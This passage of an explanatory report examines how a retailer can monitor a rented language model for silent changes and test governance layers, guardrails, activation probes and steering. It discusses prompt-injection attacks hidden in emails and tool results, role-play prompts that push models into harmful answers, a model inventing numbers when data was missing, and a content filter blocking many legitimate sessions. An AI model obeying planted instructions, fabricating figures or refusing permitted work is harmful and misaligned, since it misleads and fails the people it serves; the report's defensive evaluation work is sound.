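A chi-squared test compares these counts with the counts expected if both columns came from the same distribution. For each cell, it squares the difference and divides by the expected count, then it adds the results. Here the sum is 10.1, which gives a p-value of 0.006. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about six times in 1,000. But with 20 test prompts, the probability that at least one would show such a difference by chance is about 12%. The retailer should collect another 100 answers to that prompt before it concludes that the model has changed.

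### Testing whether it is still the same model

Researchers have developed more general tests of whether an API still serves the same model, but the early ones were expensive or insensitive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions that needed thousands of queries. The paper also tests model equality testing, a newer method that compares samples of longer answers. Running this method hourly would cost about $146 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, and its AUROC on small changes was only 0.67.

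One method sends the letter "x", requests a single token, and compares the average token probabilities from two periods. It costs $0.14 a year, scores 0.915, and can detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints (a model as served by one provider) for more than four months found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a specific change, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method needs token probabilities, which providers are withdrawing.

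*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs only the model's output text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature 0, such a prompt produces both tokens over repeated runs, but even a tiny change in the model can break the tie. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, the method detected eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The method works best at temperature 0, so it suits many open-weight endpoints better than the newest commercial models.

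Two other tests have narrower uses. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares an API with a reference copy that the tester can run, so it cannot be used on closed models. *You've Changed* (2025) compares the distributions of text features and examines what happens when the model changes while the tester is still collecting answers.

The most practical test for the retailer comes from Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*. They designed it to catch resellers that secretly substitute a cheaper model. It asks the model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers or colours, because models have different favourites. Five such prompts, each sent 50 times, make up one test. A chi-squared test on each prompt gives a p-value, and the method combines the five:

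T = average of tan[π(0.5 − p)]

combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T) / π

If four prompts give 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined value is 0.005, so one revealing prompt isn't lost among the others.

The benchmark covered 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four models that Miao and colleagues studied in more detail, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time and cost at most five cents. Building the reference takes 5,000 requests and costs up to 96 cents.

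Those results are for complete substitution. When a provider sends only some requests to another model, the test can estimate the share, but with 50 answers per prompt the typical error is about six percentage points when requests are split evenly. It could easily miss a fault affecting 0.8% of requests. Adding a system prompt or limiting output length also sometimes triggered the test, even though the model was the same. The retailer should therefore keep every setting fixed and use the test as a quick daily check alongside its own prompts, which show whether the model's handling of refunds or identity checks has changed.

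### Monitoring all conversations together

Test prompts cover only the situations the retailer thought of, so the retailer should also monitor real traffic. In the earlier CUSUM example, the retailer wanted to catch a rise in soft-rule violations from 2% to 8% of turns. With 10,000 conversations a week, it has about 57,000 turns a day. Suppose it checks a random 10,000 of them.

The threshold of 4 was reasonable for a single conversation, but here it would produce about four false alarms a day. If turns are independent, a threshold of h guarantees an average of at least e<sup>h</sup> turns between false alarms. For a guaranteed average of a million turns, or 100 days, the retailer needs:

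h = ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8

At a violation rate of 8%, the total rises by about 0.053 per turn, so it reaches the threshold after roughly 13.8 / 0.0528 ≈ 262 turns, or 38 minutes at 10,000 turns a day. Making the guarantee ten times as long adds only about 44 turns to the delay.

A fault that affects only some requests can cause such a rise. If 16% of requests went to a faulty server and 40% of its replies broke a rule, the overall rate would be about 8%. If only 0.8% of requests went there, the rate would rise to 2.3%, and this detector would probably miss it. With these settings, the total tends to rise only when the violation rate exceeds about 4.4%. The retailer could run a second detector, tuned to a rise from 2% to 3%, which would catch smaller changes but take longer to do so.

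The normal rate has to be accurate. If the true rate is 2%, the guarantee is conservative and false alarms would be more than ten years apart on average, but at 3% they would come about every two weeks.

Checking one random turn from each conversation largely avoids false alarms from clustered violations. The retailer would then check about 1,430 turns a day and would need about four and a half hours to detect the same rise.

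### Why repeated checks need a different test

An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate is valid for one planned look at the data. If the retailer runs it on new data every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. Adding each day's data to the same growing sample doesn't solve this, because staff who keep checking until the p-value falls below 0.05 will eventually get an alarm even if nothing has changed.

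Bhardwaj and colleagues use a type of test that remains valid even if the retailer checks the result after every turn and stops at any time. It works like a bet against the claim that the violation rate is at most 2%. The retailer starts with an imaginary 1 euro and multiplies it by 4 after each violation and by 0.939 after each clean turn. If the claim is true, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 euros is at most 5%. If the rate is 8%, the money reaches 20 euros after about 57 turns.

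The logarithms of these multipliers are the steps in the CUSUM example (ln 4 = 1.386 and ln 0.939 = −0.063). CUSUM never falls below zero, but the bet keeps losing money during normal operation. After a month without problems, almost nothing would be left, and the bet would take far too long to detect a new problem. The bet therefore suits a trial with a clear start, such as a week with a new model. CUSUM suits monitoring with no end date, but it will eventually raise a false alarm, so its guarantee is about the average time between false alarms.

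The betting test works even if turns depend on one another, as long as the chance of a violation stays at or below 2% at each turn, given everything that came before. A chat that has slipped into the wrong language breaks this condition, which is another reason to check one turn per conversation.

### Finding out what changed

The overall violation rate can rise because the mix of requests has changed, even if the model hasn't. Suppose the assistant breaks a soft rule on 1% of turns about delivery and 5% of turns about refunds. If refunds go from a quarter of turns to three quarters after Christmas, the overall rate doubles from 2% to 4%, even though the assistant behaves as before. Comparing rates within each type of request would show that neither rate had changed.

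The retailer's own software can also make the model seem to have changed. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three changes in products built around the model and found that the API was unaffected. One change was a system prompt instruction to write less, which hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. A retailer that edits its own prompt could make the same mistake and blame the provider.

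Three comparisons distinguish most causes. The retailer sends its saved test requests unchanged, sends the same customer messages with its current prompt and tools, and has the judge rescore 200 old replies. Code should score the first two comparisons so that a change in the judge can't affect them.

| What changed | Saved requests | Same messages, current prompt | Old replies, scored again |
|---|---|---|---|
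| Model or serving software | Different | Different | Same |
| Retailer's prompt or tools | Same | Different | Same |
| Judge | Same | Same | Different |
| Customers | Same | Same | Same |

Two changes can happen at once, so the retailer should never replace the judge and the assistant's model in the same week. If all three comparisons show no difference, a change in the customers is the most likely explanation, but a fault that affects few requests or only unusual ones would give the same result.

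The provider's status page can confirm a suspected change. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed a possible problem with three of its APIs, initially without giving a cause. A clean status page is much weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the provider may not have noticed the fault yet. Anthropic began investigating in late August 2025, about three weeks after the first fault appeared.

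### Switching to a new version

The retailer should start testing the replacement as soon as a retirement notice arrives, because 60 days is not long if the layer's code also has to change. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the recommended replacement for Claude Sonnet 4.5, returns an error if a request forces the model to use a tool, so a layer that forces an identity lookup at the start of each chat would stop working.

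The retailer also has to measure the new model's normal violation rate and reset its detectors, which may otherwise treat harmless differences as faults. It can start by sending a small share of new sessions to the new model and comparing them with sessions on the old model from the same days, so that both groups have a similar mix of customers. Sessions already in progress should stay on the old model, because a switch can discard earlier reasoning. For example, when a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to an older model, Anthropic drops the earlier reasoning without returning an error.

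## Testing whether the layer works

Once the retailer has built its layer, it needs to know how much harm the layer prevents and how much lost service, delay and expense it causes. Most published tests measure only part of this. Many compare the full layer with a model whose prompt leaves out the rules, so they can't show whether adding a few sentences to the prompt would have worked as well.

### Designing a fair test

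The retailer should run the same fixed model version in three setups:

- **No layer:** the assistant has its tools and a job description, but not the five rules.
- **Instruction only:** the system prompt also states the rules.
- **Full layer:** the prompt states the rules and the layer enforces them.

The difference between "no layer" and "instruction only" is the effect of writing the rules down, and the difference between "instruction only" and "full layer" is what the retailer gets from building the layer.

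The test could use 200 ordinary and 100 hostile conversations based on past chats. The retailer plays each one in all three setups, against a copy of the payment system that moves no money. A fixed script for the customer makes the setups easy to compare, but a scripted customer may keep demanding a refund that the assistant has already granted. A second model can play the customer more realistically, but its behaviour would vary, so each conversation would need several runs.

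A layer that refused everything would never break a rule, so the retailer has to measure more than violations:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Violations | Share of sessions that break a rule, according to the payment and account systems |
| Task success | Share of sessions in which customers get what the policy entitles them to |
| False alarms | Share of ordinary sessions in which the layer blocks or holds something the rules allow |
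| Delay | Median added time, and the added time on the slowest 5% of turns |
| Cost | Model fees and staff time per session |

The violation count should not come from the layer's own log. If the layer fails to recognise a goodwill credit as a refund, its log will contain the same mistake.

The retailer should count sessions and not turns, because one early mistake can cause the next ten. Suppose 6 of the 200 ordinary sessions include an unapproved refund with the instruction only, and none do with the full layer. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time, so the layer probably helps. But a clean result has limits. With no violations in n independent sessions, the highest violation rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is:

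1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

For 200 sessions this is 1.5%, or about 150 of the retailer's 10,000 weekly conversations. Reducing it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean sessions.

The test conversations also have to be different from those used to write the rules. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded sessions in which outside text contained planted instructions. Rules written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Rules derived from the same attacks reduced it to 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues warn that this figure comes from testing the rules on the material used to write them.

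### What the code guarantees and what needs an experiment

The retailer can test a rule enforced by code without running 3,000 conversations. It can replace the model with a short program that requests every kind of forbidden refund, and run that program against the refund check thousands of times without paying for model calls. It still needs to test with a real model to learn how often the model attempts such refunds, whether honest customers still get served, and whether the assistant explains a held refund correctly.

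A study of an electricity control room illustrates the difference. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, describe an assistant that analyses a computer model of the Greek transmission grid. Its layer enforces four rules:

- The assistant can run only tools on an approved list.
- It can take at most five steps per request.
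- Actions with side effects, such as starting a forecast, need the operator's approval.
- Every number in the results must come from the analysis software.

For the last rule, the model writes a reference such as "F1" and the layer inserts the value with its unit and time. If the model writes a number itself, the layer withholds the answer and shows a plain summary of the software's results instead.

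The researchers ran 118 tasks three times each in three versions of the system. One version removed the layer, and another kept the layer but replaced the model with a simple rule-based program:

| Result | Model and layer | Model only | Layer and simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unapproved action | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Answers whose numbers all had support | 100% | 39.2% | 100% |
| Ordinary analysis tasks completed | 92.5% | 47.3% | 77.4% |

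The 45 runs are all those that required approval (15 tasks, three times each). In most of them, the operator asked for an action, the model requested the right tool, and no step held the request for approval. This result follows almost automatically from removing the approval step, so it isn't evidence that the model was reckless. The study also didn't test simply instructing the model, in the prompt, to wait for approval.

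The rules held in all 1,416 runs with four models, which had 12 to 35 billion parameters and ran on the researchers' own hardware. A working approval check should behave the same with any model, so this is mainly a successful software test. Mylonas and colleagues calculate a lower limit of about 99.8% for compliance by treating repeated runs of a task as independent. For the approval rule, counting each of the 15 tasks once gives a lower limit of only 82%. Inspecting every route to the protected tools would give the retailer better assurance than either figure.

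We learn more from testing the number rule. In all 30 runs where data was missing, the model without the layer answered with invented values. However, the 39.2% figure comes from removing several protections together. When the researchers removed only the two steps that summarise results and check answers, 93.2% of answers still had full support. Task success was also low without the layer because answers with unsupported numbers counted as failures. The model without the layer still chose the right tool 95.2% of the time, almost as often as the full system.

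The layer could not fix the error when the model chose the wrong tool or arguments. This happened in 11 of 310 ordinary tasks in a larger set of runs. For example, the model reported a generation forecast when the operator had asked about demand. All the numbers in these answers were genuine, even though the answers were wrong. The retailer's assistant could similarly quote a real price from the wrong order. The checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, compared with almost two seconds for the model.

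If most customers only want to know where their parcel is, the retailer should also use the simple program's score to check whether it needs a language model for those questions.

### Tests that may not involve a model

Passing many tests can reveal little about how a model behaves. Satcha's post on the forum LessWrong, *Multi-layer governance architecture experiment for LLMs*, describes a software wrapper with three tiers. One looks for suspicious patterns in messages, another scores the risk and decides what to do, and the last checks that decision against expected behaviour. Across 73 tests, the system failed whenever a tier was missing. With all three in place, it moved towards refusal as pressure increased.

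Neither the post nor the abstract of the accompanying paper, *The Triquetra Under Pressure* (2026), names a language model, so the tests may have run the wrapper's code on prepared inputs instead of calling a live model. Satcha has published the code, so readers can check this before relying on the results.

Testing with a live model would still leave two problems. Tiers designed to depend on one another will fail when one is removed, so the removal tests partly just confirm that the tiers were designed that way. The post also reports no ordinary conversations, so a system that refused every customer could look just as good.

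One of Satcha's tests simulated a failure of the part that makes decisions and confirmed that the system still refused. The test is worth copying, and the retailer could do so by disconnecting its payment lookup during a test session and checking that refunds stop.

### Rules in code compared with rules in the prompt

Of these studies, Xiao and colleagues' tests of ContrAgent come closest to the three-way comparison. It blocked slightly more forbidden customer-service tasks than a procedure in the prompt did, and the agent completed far more of the permitted ones with ContrAgent.

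The difference grew with a weaker model and with longer procedures. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt version blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. ContrAgent's completion rate fell from 90% to 68%, because blocking a weak model's wrong actions doesn't make it choose the right ones. On the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash, the prompt version completed 18% of permitted tasks with ten or more constraints, while ContrAgent completed all of them.

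ContrAgent was also faster, adding a median of 0.14 seconds per task, compared with 0.9 for the longer prompt and 1.3 for a model judge. When the researchers replayed recorded sessions from 23 models, its rules wrongly blocked fewer than 1% of safe sessions for 19 of the models and at most 4.5% for the other four.

ContrAgent appears to have run without the procedure in the prompt, so the test compares enforcing the procedure in code with stating it in a prompt, and doesn't measure the two together. If a long prompt makes the model refuse permitted tasks, adding a layer will not stop those refusals. The retailer should therefore add a fourth setup to its own test, with the layer on and no detailed rules in the prompt.

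Two features of the study favour ContrAgent. Its rules came from the benchmark's formal procedures, which are much clearer than a company's policy document usually is, and two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent grew out of. The results were weaker on the replayed sessions, where the rules caught only 55% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 95 unsafe sessions. Those agents probably already had the procedure in their prompts, which would leave mostly subtler violations.

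The quality of the rules also limited AgentSpec, the small rule language described earlier. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) report that it prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions and all hazardous actions in tests of embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment. It also kept autonomous vehicles within the law in every test. They then had OpenAI's o1 write the rules. For embodied agents, about 96% of the actions these rules flagged were hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. The o1-written driving rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. A company that lets a model draft its rules still needs someone to check for what the draft missed.

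### What the contract experiments measured

Bhardwaj's main experiment on behavioural contracts compared agents that had the rules in their prompt and a monitor checking every turn with agents that had neither. Each of seven models gave financial advice in 30 six-turn sessions per condition. None of Bhardwaj's tests included agents that had the rules in their prompt but no monitor.

Compliance with hard rules averaged 97.3% with contracts and 96.1% without, and the gain was significant for only two models. In this experiment the monitor logged hard violations without correcting them, so the rules in the prompt could explain the whole gain.

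Compliance with soft rules was lower with contracts, at 82.9% compared with 98.2% without them. Bhardwaj calls this a "transparency effect" and argues that contracts reveal violations that would otherwise go unnoticed. But Bhardwaj also applied the checks to the sessions without contracts, and they detected an average of 0.1 soft violations per session there, compared with 6.15 in the sessions with contracts. If the checks were identical, as the paper states, the agents with contracts broke soft rules more often; otherwise, the comparison is invalid. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that contracts improve compliance with soft rules.

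Another experiment removed parts of the framework one at a time. Switching off automatic correction lowered an overall reliability score by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the score's formula includes successful corrections. The compliance rates, drift scores and violation counts were identical with and without correction, to the last published digit, for all four models. Bhardwaj describes the sessions as independent, but independent runs of a language model should differ at least slightly, so the identical figures need an explanation.

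The evidence that contracts limit drift is also weak. In 12-turn sessions, drift rose in the second half for all four models, so the sessions were too short to show it levelling off. Sessions without a contract had no drift score for comparison.

Bhardwaj also built a benchmark of 200 scenarios, but its records already mark the facts that determine a violation, such as whether a reply contains personal data. High accuracy shows that the code applies its rules correctly to those facts. Bhardwaj acknowledges that it doesn't show whether the system can find personal data in real text. A later paper by Bhardwaj and colleagues took the framework as given and tested combinations of agents, so it doesn't settle these questions.

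### Gubernaut, a controller that reads only numbers

Some layers try to change the tone of a model's replies instead of blocking actions. Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, describes one meant to keep a model calm when a user insults, flatters or provokes it. Each turn has four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the user's message and rates its intensity, I, from 0 to 1 and its valence, v, from −1 (hostile) to +1 (friendly).
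2. Code measures how repetitive the recent messages are.
3. The controller, which is also ordinary code, uses these three numbers to choose an instruction for the main model.
4. The main model reads the conversation and writes its reply under that instruction.

The controller's main variable is called arousal, although Sharma makes no claim that the system feels anything. The controller first calculates how provoking the message is:

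P = I × max(0, −v)

It then updates arousal, keeping the result within fixed limits:

new arousal = old arousal + g × P − d

Here g sets how quickly arousal rises and d how quickly it falls. Sharma withholds both values, so this example uses g = 0.2 and d = 0.05 for illustration. A message with I = 0.8 and v = −0.9 has P = 0.72, so it raises arousal by 0.2 × 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.094. Four such messages raise it from 0 to about 0.38. An emotional apology with I = 0.7 and v = 0.6 has P = 0, so arousal falls by 0.05.

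When arousal is high or a message is extremely hostile, the controller sends the model an instruction to respond to the evidence and not mirror the hostility. It also lowers the temperature if the model allows that. If the conversation is repeating itself, the controller sends an instruction to try a new approach. For a few turns after an attack, it sends a note that the tension is over, unless the latest message is hostile.

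The controller never receives text, so a user can't give it instructions. This protects only the controller, because the small model that supplies the ratings and the main model that writes the reply both read the user's message. Sharma acknowledges that a hostile message in a warm tone may get a friendly rating.

#### The test and its results

Sharma tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. Each model wrote replies with and without the controller, and all four then judged every reply from 1 (calm) to 5 (highly reactive). This gave 16 combinations of writer and judge. The main comparison used 17 single messages, three of them neutral, with three replies to each. In a second part, each model went through five scripted ten-turn conversations, once with the controller and once without.

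Replies were calmer with the controller in 15 of the 16 combinations, and significantly so in 13. These are the averages across judges for the single messages:

| Model writing the replies | Average drop in reactivity | Judges with a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.48 points | 4 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.61 | 4 of 4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.47 | 4 of 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |

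GPT-5.5 was already calm without the controller, so it had little room to improve. With Gemini as the judge, its replies were 0.04 points more reactive with the controller than without it, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Before running the test, Sharma set a target of improvement in all 16 combinations, and reports that the controller missed it.

The 16 combinations amount to results for only four models, because the four judges rated the same replies. The single messages hardly test the arousal rule, which is meant to add up hostility over several turns. The scripted conversations do test it, and replies in them were calmer for every model, but there were only five scripts.

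#### Whether the controller caused the effect

Sharma considers recovery the clearest evidence that the controller works. In two of the scripts, the user attacks the model for four turns and then apologises for three. Arousal rose during the attack and fell during the apology with all four models. With Claude Opus 4.8, for example, it fell from 0.33 to 0.26 to 0.19. Judges rated the replies 1 or 2 on every apology turn. Sharma argues that a fixed instruction to stay calm has no memory and so could not produce this rise and fall.

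But the formula guarantees this fall in arousal once the small model stops rating messages as hostile. The user sees only the replies, and their tone did not necessarily change with arousal. Gemini's replies with the controller averaged 1.00, the calmest possible score, while the user was still attacking, so they could not become calmer afterwards. A fixed instruction might have kept them just as calm throughout.

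Sharma's log of five failures contains a further clue:

- The first version ignored valence, so heartfelt apologies raised arousal.
- After Sharma fixed this, arousal fell but the model stayed defensive. Sharma added the message that the tension was over.
- That message then appeared in the middle of attacks, so Sharma made it depend on the latest rating.
- In a practice run, the test software failed to pass on the valence. P was always zero and the controller never reacted to hostility, but the run still passed.
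- The controller did not make GPT-5.5 calmer in Gemini's judgement.

The study did not test an instruction-only version, and the practice run comes closest to one. Sharma attributes that run's result to the calm default instruction, a text describing the system's values, and a lower temperature. These fixed elements could also explain some or even most of the improvement in the main test, because the comparison model there had only a plain assistant prompt. Sharma says the next priority is a test against a fixed instruction.

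The results also rely on model judges, with no human ratings. Sharma didn't measure whether the replies solved the user's problem, or how much delay and cost the extra model call added. In a script that moved from flattery to contempt, Claude Opus 4.8 with the controller drifted further towards talking about itself than it did without the controller, although the other three models did better.

Sharma has published every reply and judge's score, so anyone can have the replies judged again, but has withheld the controller's constants, the prompts, the judging instructions and the test messages, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. Sharma also founded Gubernaut Research and has an interest in the result. The retailer should first add a sentence about staying calm with angry customers to its prompt, and consider a controller only if that fails in its own chats.

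### False alarms from existing guardrails

Ready-made guardrails can block ordinary work. Bhardwaj found this by accident while testing contracts on Microsoft's Azure platform. The default content filter blocked 40% to 60% of legitimate financial-advice sessions, apparently because the contract's rules contained phrases such as "prohibited" and "session termination". Bhardwaj reworded the rules and switched to a less restrictive filter.

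This was an unplanned test of the filter, and the rate depends on how Bhardwaj worded the contract. It still shows why the retailer should test the whole system together. A line in the retailer's state block such as "refunds prohibited until identity confirmed" might trigger the provider's filter.

AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in material such as emails, allows a broader comparison. Xiao and colleagues compiled its published results for several defences on the older model GPT-4o and added their own for ContrAgent:

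| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 72.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 27.8% | 85.5% |
| Classifier for planted instructions | 8.0% | 41.9% |
| Model that removes unneeded tools | 6.8% | 71.8% |
| ContrAgent | 11.1% | 71.8% |

The classifier stopped most attacks, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 31 percentage points. Removing unneeded tools stopped slightly more attacks and barely lowered the completion rate, which supports the retailer's plan to withhold the refund tool until the customer has passed the identity check. ContrAgent's figures come from replaying recorded sessions, so they don't show what the agent would have done after a block.

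The same comparison reports an attack success rate of only 1.75% for LlamaFirewall, a guardrail from Meta, but no figure for ordinary tasks. A buyer therefore can't tell whether the guardrail is accurate or just strict. The retailer should ask any vendor for the false-alarm rate per session on customer-service chats, then measure that rate on its own chats.

### How much weight each result deserves

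| Claim | Design | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced rules hold with any model (Mylonas and colleagues) | 118 tasks on four self-hosted models | No violations in 1,416 runs | Strong for the tested tasks, but mostly true by construction |
| A layer keeps unsupported numbers out of answers (Mylonas and colleagues) | Same model with and without the layer | 100% of answers supported, against 39.2% | Moderate, because the test removed several protections at once |
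| Code enforces procedures better than a prompt (Xiao and colleagues) | No policy, policy in the prompt, model judge and code | 98% of forbidden tasks blocked and 90% of permitted ones completed | Moderate to strong; the best design here, but on older models and with unusually clear rules |
| AgentSpec rules prevent hazards (Wang, Poskitt and Sun) | Code, embodied agents and driving | From over 90% to 100%; model-written rules caught 71% of embodied hazards | Moderate, and dependent on the rules |
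| Contracts improve compliance (Bhardwaj) | With and without a contract, no instruction-only version | Hard compliance 1.2 points higher, soft compliance 15.3 points lower | Weak |
| Gubernaut makes models calmer (Sharma) | With and without the whole system, four model judges | Calmer in 15 of 16 combinations, significantly in 13 | Moderate for the whole system on reactive models, weak for the controller itself |
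| Three tiers protect better than two (Satcha) | 73 tests, no language model named | Every two-tier version failed | Very weak as evidence about models |
| Azure's default filter blocks legitimate sessions (Bhardwaj) | Accidental finding in one experiment | 40% to 60% blocked | Weak as a general rate, but a good reason to test filters and rules together |

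## What to leave to the model's own alignment

The model the retailer rents already avoids many kinds of harm because its provider trained it to. This is model-internal alignment, meaning behaviour that comes from training or from intervening in the model's internal computation. The retailer needs less software for each rule it leaves to the model, but that rule then depends on a process the retailer can't see.

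### The case for the layer

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) takes this case furthest. It argues that safety belongs in the system around the model, which should block dangerous actions and require proof that safe ones were carried out. From the titles of 28,560 papers at three large machine-learning conferences, it estimates that papers on training outnumber those on deployment by a factor of 8 to 12. The count measures how researchers spend their time and is not evidence that either approach works better.

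The argument for a layer has three premises:

1. Training gives a model tendencies and cannot encode one customer's rules.
2. Code can guarantee any rule it can observe.
3. A company can audit outside checks, change them the same day, and keep them when it replaces the model.

The part about tendencies is well supported. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) explains in statistical terms that training makes bad courses of action less likely but does not check any particular one when the model runs. The part about one customer's rules is overstated. A shared model's training can't contain the retailer's 200-euro limit, but it does teach the model to follow instructions, so the retailer can put the limit in the prompt. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, a procedure in the prompt blocked 94% of forbidden tasks. A better argument for the layer is that neither training nor a fixed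 prompt can include the fact that somebody refunded 150 euros by phone yesterday.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that an agent will keep to its rules whatever its model does, as long as every effect passes through the monitor and the monitor can observe it. Kaptein and colleagues similarly distinguish enforced checks from voluntary ones, which the agent calls itself and may skip. If an employee types a refund directly into the payment system, the retailer's guarantee doesn't cover it unless that system also requires the check.

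A layer can also enforce a rule perfectly and still fail to prevent the harm the rule was meant to stop. If a retailer requires approval to refund any customer more than 200 euros in total, a fraudster can open 100 accounts, get 190 euros refunded on each, and take 19,000 euros without breaking the rule.

The practical advantages hold best for checks written in code, because an auditor can read the refund rule and rerun an old decision. A model judge is harder to audit, and Marín and Chaudhary point out that it creates a new problem of "governing the governor". Fast changes also carry a risk, because a mistaken rule reaches every conversation as quickly as a good one.

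A company can only partly keep its governance layer when the model changes. The refund rule can stay the same, but the software that applies it may stop working properly. In July 2026, two versions of the LiteLLM gateway mishandled a change in how new Claude models and the coding tool Claude Code use system messages. According to LiteLLM, answers stayed correct, but the affected teams' daily spending rose two- to threefold because the provider could no longer reuse earlier work on the same conversation.

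### The case for alignment in the model

Suppose a customer waiting for a replacement kettle writes, "It sparks a bit when I switch it on, but I can use it till Friday, right?" None of the retailer's five rules covers this. A well-trained model will tell the customer to unplug the kettle, even though nobody at the retailer anticipated the question. The governance layer would let a dangerous answer through because it breaks no rule.

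The model also uses the whole conversation to interpret each message. It can recognise "Third kettle this year, brilliant service" as a complaint and respond to it as it writes the reply. A judge could also recognise the sarcasm, but it would need a separate call, which takes time and can fail. Good training may also leave little for an outside check to correct. Sharma's controller, for example, barely changed GPT-5.5's behaviour, which was already calm.

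The layer interrupts fewer conversations when the model is better aligned. If the assistant tries to pay an unapproved refund in 1% of the retailer's 10,000 weekly conversations, the refund check interrupts 100 chats a week, compared with one if it tries in 0.01%. The retailer pays no unapproved refunds in either case, but staff have much less to sort out with the second assistant.

One reply is that training makes good behaviour likely but not certain. In *The Assistant Axis*, the three open-weight models tested gave harmful responses to between 0.5% and 4.5% of harmful questions asked plainly, and to between 65% and 89% when a prompt first told them to play a character likely to comply. The study concludes that training "only loosely tethers" a model to its usual character.

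The same study is somewhat reassuring about ordinary shop conversations. How far a reply moved from the assistant character depended mainly on the latest user message, and requests for practical, limited tasks kept the models close to that character. But as in the therapy conversations mentioned earlier, a model may behave less dependably with a customer returning a gift after a death in the family than with one asking about a parcel.

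The other reply is that customers cannot inspect a model's alignment and can only test its behavior. Passing a test is evidence only about conversations like those tested, so it does not cover the sparking kettle if nobody included that case.

### What only the provider can do

Providers can also read the model's activations while it runs, which is an option between training and outside checks. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. It adds little computation because the model has already produced them.

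A current example comes from Reflection AI, which makes the model Beam. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe with about 350,000 parameters, tiny beside Beam's 501 billion. It works in three steps at every token:

1. It compresses activations from selected layers of the model into a short list of numbers.
2. It combines these numbers with a running memory of the conversation so far.
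3. It produces a harm score between 0 and 1 and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold.

The researchers labelled each request, action or explanation separately, so the probe could learn to raise its score for a harmful request and lower it when the model refused. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages. A text monitor using the model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. In a replay of recorded attacks, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, where an attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response. Running the probe on an extra graphics processor reduced the system's output speed by 0.6%.

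These are a company's results on its own model. A language model labelled both the training and test data, except for passages where it reached no definite answer, so the test probably omits some of the hardest cases. The harmless conversations were deliberately difficult, however, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic may be well below 5%.

Google has used probes in its public Gemini service. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains that training a model to refuse harmful requests is not yet robust enough on its own. In tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the probes performed about as well as a language-model classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers changed the design. None of their methods greatly reduced the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

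The retailer cannot copy the probe, but it can copy the way Google's researchers combined it with a language model. They trusted the probe when its score was very high or very low, and called the language model only for the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone. The retailer could let its complaint classifier decide the clear cases and send the rest to a judge. If 8% of turns were uncertain, the judge would run on about three turns in a 40-turn conversation.

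Providers can also change activations, which is called steering. *The Assistant Axis* describes a version called activation capping. The researchers first find a direction v in the model's internal space that separates its normal assistant character from other characters. At each token they measure how far the activation h points in that direction, and correct it if the value is below a minimum τ:

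new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5 and the measured value is 2, the formula adds 3 in the assistant direction. If the value is 7, nothing changes. On two open-weight models, capping reduced harmful responses to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four ability tests. At the starting rates above, the models would still respond harmfully to between 26% and 35% of the prompts. The researchers chose the best setting using these same tests, so the result may somewhat overstate the benefit.

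Steering can also target hostile instructions. *CounterSteer* (2026) adjusts activations only where the model reads the result of a tool call, to stop it from obeying commands hidden there, and needs no extra model calls. But *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that steering helps some inputs and harms others, and that a fixed setting can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

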